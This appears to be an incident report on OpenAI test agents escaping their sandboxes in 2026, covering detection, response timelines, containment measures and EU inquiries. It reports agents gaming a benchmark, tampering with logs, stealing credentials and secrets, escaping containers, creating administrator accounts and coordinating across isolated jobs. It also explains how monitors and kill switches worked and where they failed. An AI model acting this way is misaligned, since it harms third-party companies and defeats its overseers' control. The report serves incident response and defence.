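The break-in began on Saturday 11 July. An agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal passwords while processing it, and a later dataset made a server run commands. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to controlling hosts or holding administrator rights in several clusters. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one of the private repositories and proposed adding the change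 to the main code, but no release included it.

The agents were trying to get the answers to their test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the operation did not improve their scores.

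*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by METR and the research organisation Redwood Research. The reviewers counted about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes that took part between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours and spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it found changed the logs that its monitors and scoring programs use.

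#### Detection at the two companies

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's cloud identity. The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI.

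| Time on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store |
| 15:59 | Agents break out of a container and take control of its host |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

The first stop came more than five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents did some of their most serious damage inside OpenAI during that time. Blocking egress and pausing the runs within half an hour of the alert would have prevented all three actions in between.

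Some of these agents used a different model from the one behind most of the July intrusion. They regained administrator rights with signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of Artifactory's cache. Deleting the agents' accounts, 22 of which had administrator rights, would therefore not have kept them out for long.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders examined files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, so the two companies could connect their investigations. This might have taken much longer if OpenAI's staff had deleted the files or waited for a complete explanation before calling.

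OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. The Decoder, a news site about AI, notes that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its models were responsible. The delay was 55 days if counted from 26 May, when agents first reached the internet without permission.

Shutting the agents down completely took even longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the main model's family had stopped. Six days later, OpenAI found another version still running, with little traffic. An operator therefore needs a list of running jobs that it can search by model.

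### Investigating with language models

Hugging Face found the intrusion with help from a language model that sorts the alarms from its security software. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the model separated real signals from the usual false alarms, and the link between those signals, rather than any single alarm, exposed the break-in.

Hugging Face's investigators then had a log of more than 17,000 actions to read. They used AI agents to build a timeline, list the credentials that the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

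The investigators first tried leading models through their developers' paid services. Those services blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the intruders' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

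Hugging Face recommends having such a model tested and ready before an incident, and adds that it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. An operator could also arrange verified access to a hosted model in advance, but would still have to send the logs to an outside company. Whichever model the operator uses, someone should check the main conclusions against the original records.

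### How separate sandboxes became connected

The agents' sandboxes had no direct connection to one another, but they all used Artifactory, many with the same credential. A read-only mirror with a separate credential for each job would have made the first message board much harder to create. The mirror would also have needed strict limits on its own outgoing traffic, because Artifactory contained unknown flaws and could reach the internet.

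Agents could also have used Artifactory to get into other jobs. On 9 July, they made it store their own sandbox image under the name of a trusted one. The next job to request the trusted image could have started the agents' image instead, though OpenAI found no evidence that any job did. Checking each image against a fingerprint kept outside Artifactory would catch such a swap before the sandbox starts.

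The outage on 4 July was the most visible sign of the compromise. The agents had held administrator rights for eight days, and responders discovered the unauthorised account only because heavy traffic forced them to repair the mirror. A team that treated the failure as a capacity problem might have added a larger server and missed the account. When a shared service fails under load, an operator should identify which jobs sent the traffic and check for new accounts, programs and settings before restoring it.

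The agents used the platform of a third company, the sandbox provider Modal, without breaking its isolation. On 9 July, they found an application that a Modal customer was running for a security benchmark. It accepted requests from anyone on the internet without a login. The agents exploited it, took full control of the customer's container and used the container as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. They later used stolen credentials to connect the container to Hugging Face's private network.

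Modal confirmed that its platform and isolation had not been compromised "in any way". The agents controlled one customer's container, but the sandbox kept them from reaching the host or other tenants. But isolation does not protect a customer whose own application lets strangers run code. A platform can reduce this risk by requiring a login for every public address unless the customer opts out, and by warning customers when an application suddenly contacts new destinations. A benchmark server that joins another company's private network should trigger an alarm even if its processor use is normal.

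The agents also used publicly exposed credentials to store data in an account on another company's service. In total, the incident compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's account of an update from OpenAI. Each account holder needed a warning, although none was connected to OpenAI's tests.

### OpenAI's later measures

On 20 July, OpenAI made microVMs mandatory for every job in the affected research sandbox service. It also blocked all egress at first, and later removed Artifactory from the service. Its August plan requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk code, one at the sandbox and another around the whole cluster, so that breaking through one doesn't open a path to the internet.

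The more unusual change is a deadline for deciding whether to pause. Under the rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams at once. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the responders knew the alert was genuine but decided it didn't justify stopping the run. Under the new rule, a genuine alert of that severity leads to a pause without anyone having to predict how bad the consequences will be. On 19 July, it would have paused the runs by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

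OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, which takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the models themselves. It estimates that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the team had already received an alert two weeks earlier, and an alert helps only if the people who receive it stop the run. A company that only rents out sandboxes couldn't copy this system in full because it doesn't see the models' reasoning.

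#### How quickly OpenAI can stop a model

OpenAI's Control Room, in use by November, enforces its 35-second limit through a permission check. The monitoring software sends Control Room the job's identifier. When the job next asks a model for output, the software that runs the model refuses if the job no longer has permission. This description comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the check uses a temporarily stored answer, and OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

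OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes this limit alongside the company's other safeguards. A detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the stop works even if researchers haven't built a stopping function into their own programs. It also describes an automatic stop for any job whose model is found to have reached the internet.

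The 35 seconds begin only when someone, or the monitoring software, gives the order. In the chatbot case mentioned earlier, an agent got out through address lookups on 20 September. According to the same summary, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that, about five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had announced in August.

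TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, so some of the delay may have been technical. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. An operator can use its planted test jobs to time this response, from the first forbidden action to the end of the last process.

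Programs that a model has started can keep running after the model is stopped. In July, some of the agents' programs were on Hugging Face's servers, including one that checked for new commands every five seconds and would have kept running until Hugging Face removed it. That is another reason to notify affected companies early.

#### Measures in place and plans

The table shows which measures OpenAI described as working and which it was still developing, first in August 2026 and then in October and November.

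| Measure | August | October and November |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of untrusted code | MicroVMs or similar virtual machines required, with many jobs still paused until they met the new standard | In place for frontier training, as one of three layers |
| Network isolation | Two layers, partly in place | Frontier training runs without internet access |
| Response to a severe alert | People expected to pause the job after 30 minutes | Automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet |
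| One system to stop jobs across the company | In development | In place for all frontier research jobs, with other research jobs to follow |
| Stop without the 35-second delay | Not announced | In development |
| Attacks on the containment by OpenAI's own agents | First tests under way, continuous testing planned | Continuous |

The agents that test OpenAI's containment by attacking it have had some success. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among their findings. It is far better to find these problems in a test than in an incident, but they show that requiring microVMs did not make containment fully secure. OpenAI wants to support future training runs with *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a run is safe enough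 to continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star", so they are still a goal rather than current practice.

In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can now propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. A code-execution platform could easily adopt the same practice. It might have helped in May, when one team had seen the message board but the people who needed to know about it had not.

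#### What outsiders have verified

Outsiders have confirmed much of what happened in July. Hugging Face's records match OpenAI's on the stolen credentials, the storage account and the Artifactory server. JFrog reproduced the flaws in its software and worked with OpenAI to validate the fixes. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, although it was a paid adviser to OpenAI's side.

The review by METR and Redwood Research is the most independent account of the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, according to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But they studied what the agents did and why, rather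 than OpenAI's network or its responders, and the crucial decisions of 27 June and 5 July came before the period they concentrated on.

Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of the new network layers, the automatic stop or the 35-second limit. These claims are easy to check. An outside tester could start a harmless job, order it to stop at an unannounced time and measure how long its output continues. A customer choosing a code-execution platform can ask for the same demonstration.

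### The European Commission's inquiries

The incident has also become an early test of the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. In October, it requested information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose model Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

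As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

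It is unclear whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law covers this. The exemption may look weaker where an experiment has harmed outside organisations, though no decision has settled this yet.

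The inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic as developers of models, so they don't directly test the duties of a company that only rents out sandboxes. But such a company may hold records that a regulator or an affected organisation needs. The Commission asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had reached any organisations based in the EU. An operator can answer questions like these only if it has kept its network logs and recorded which outside systems each job contacted.
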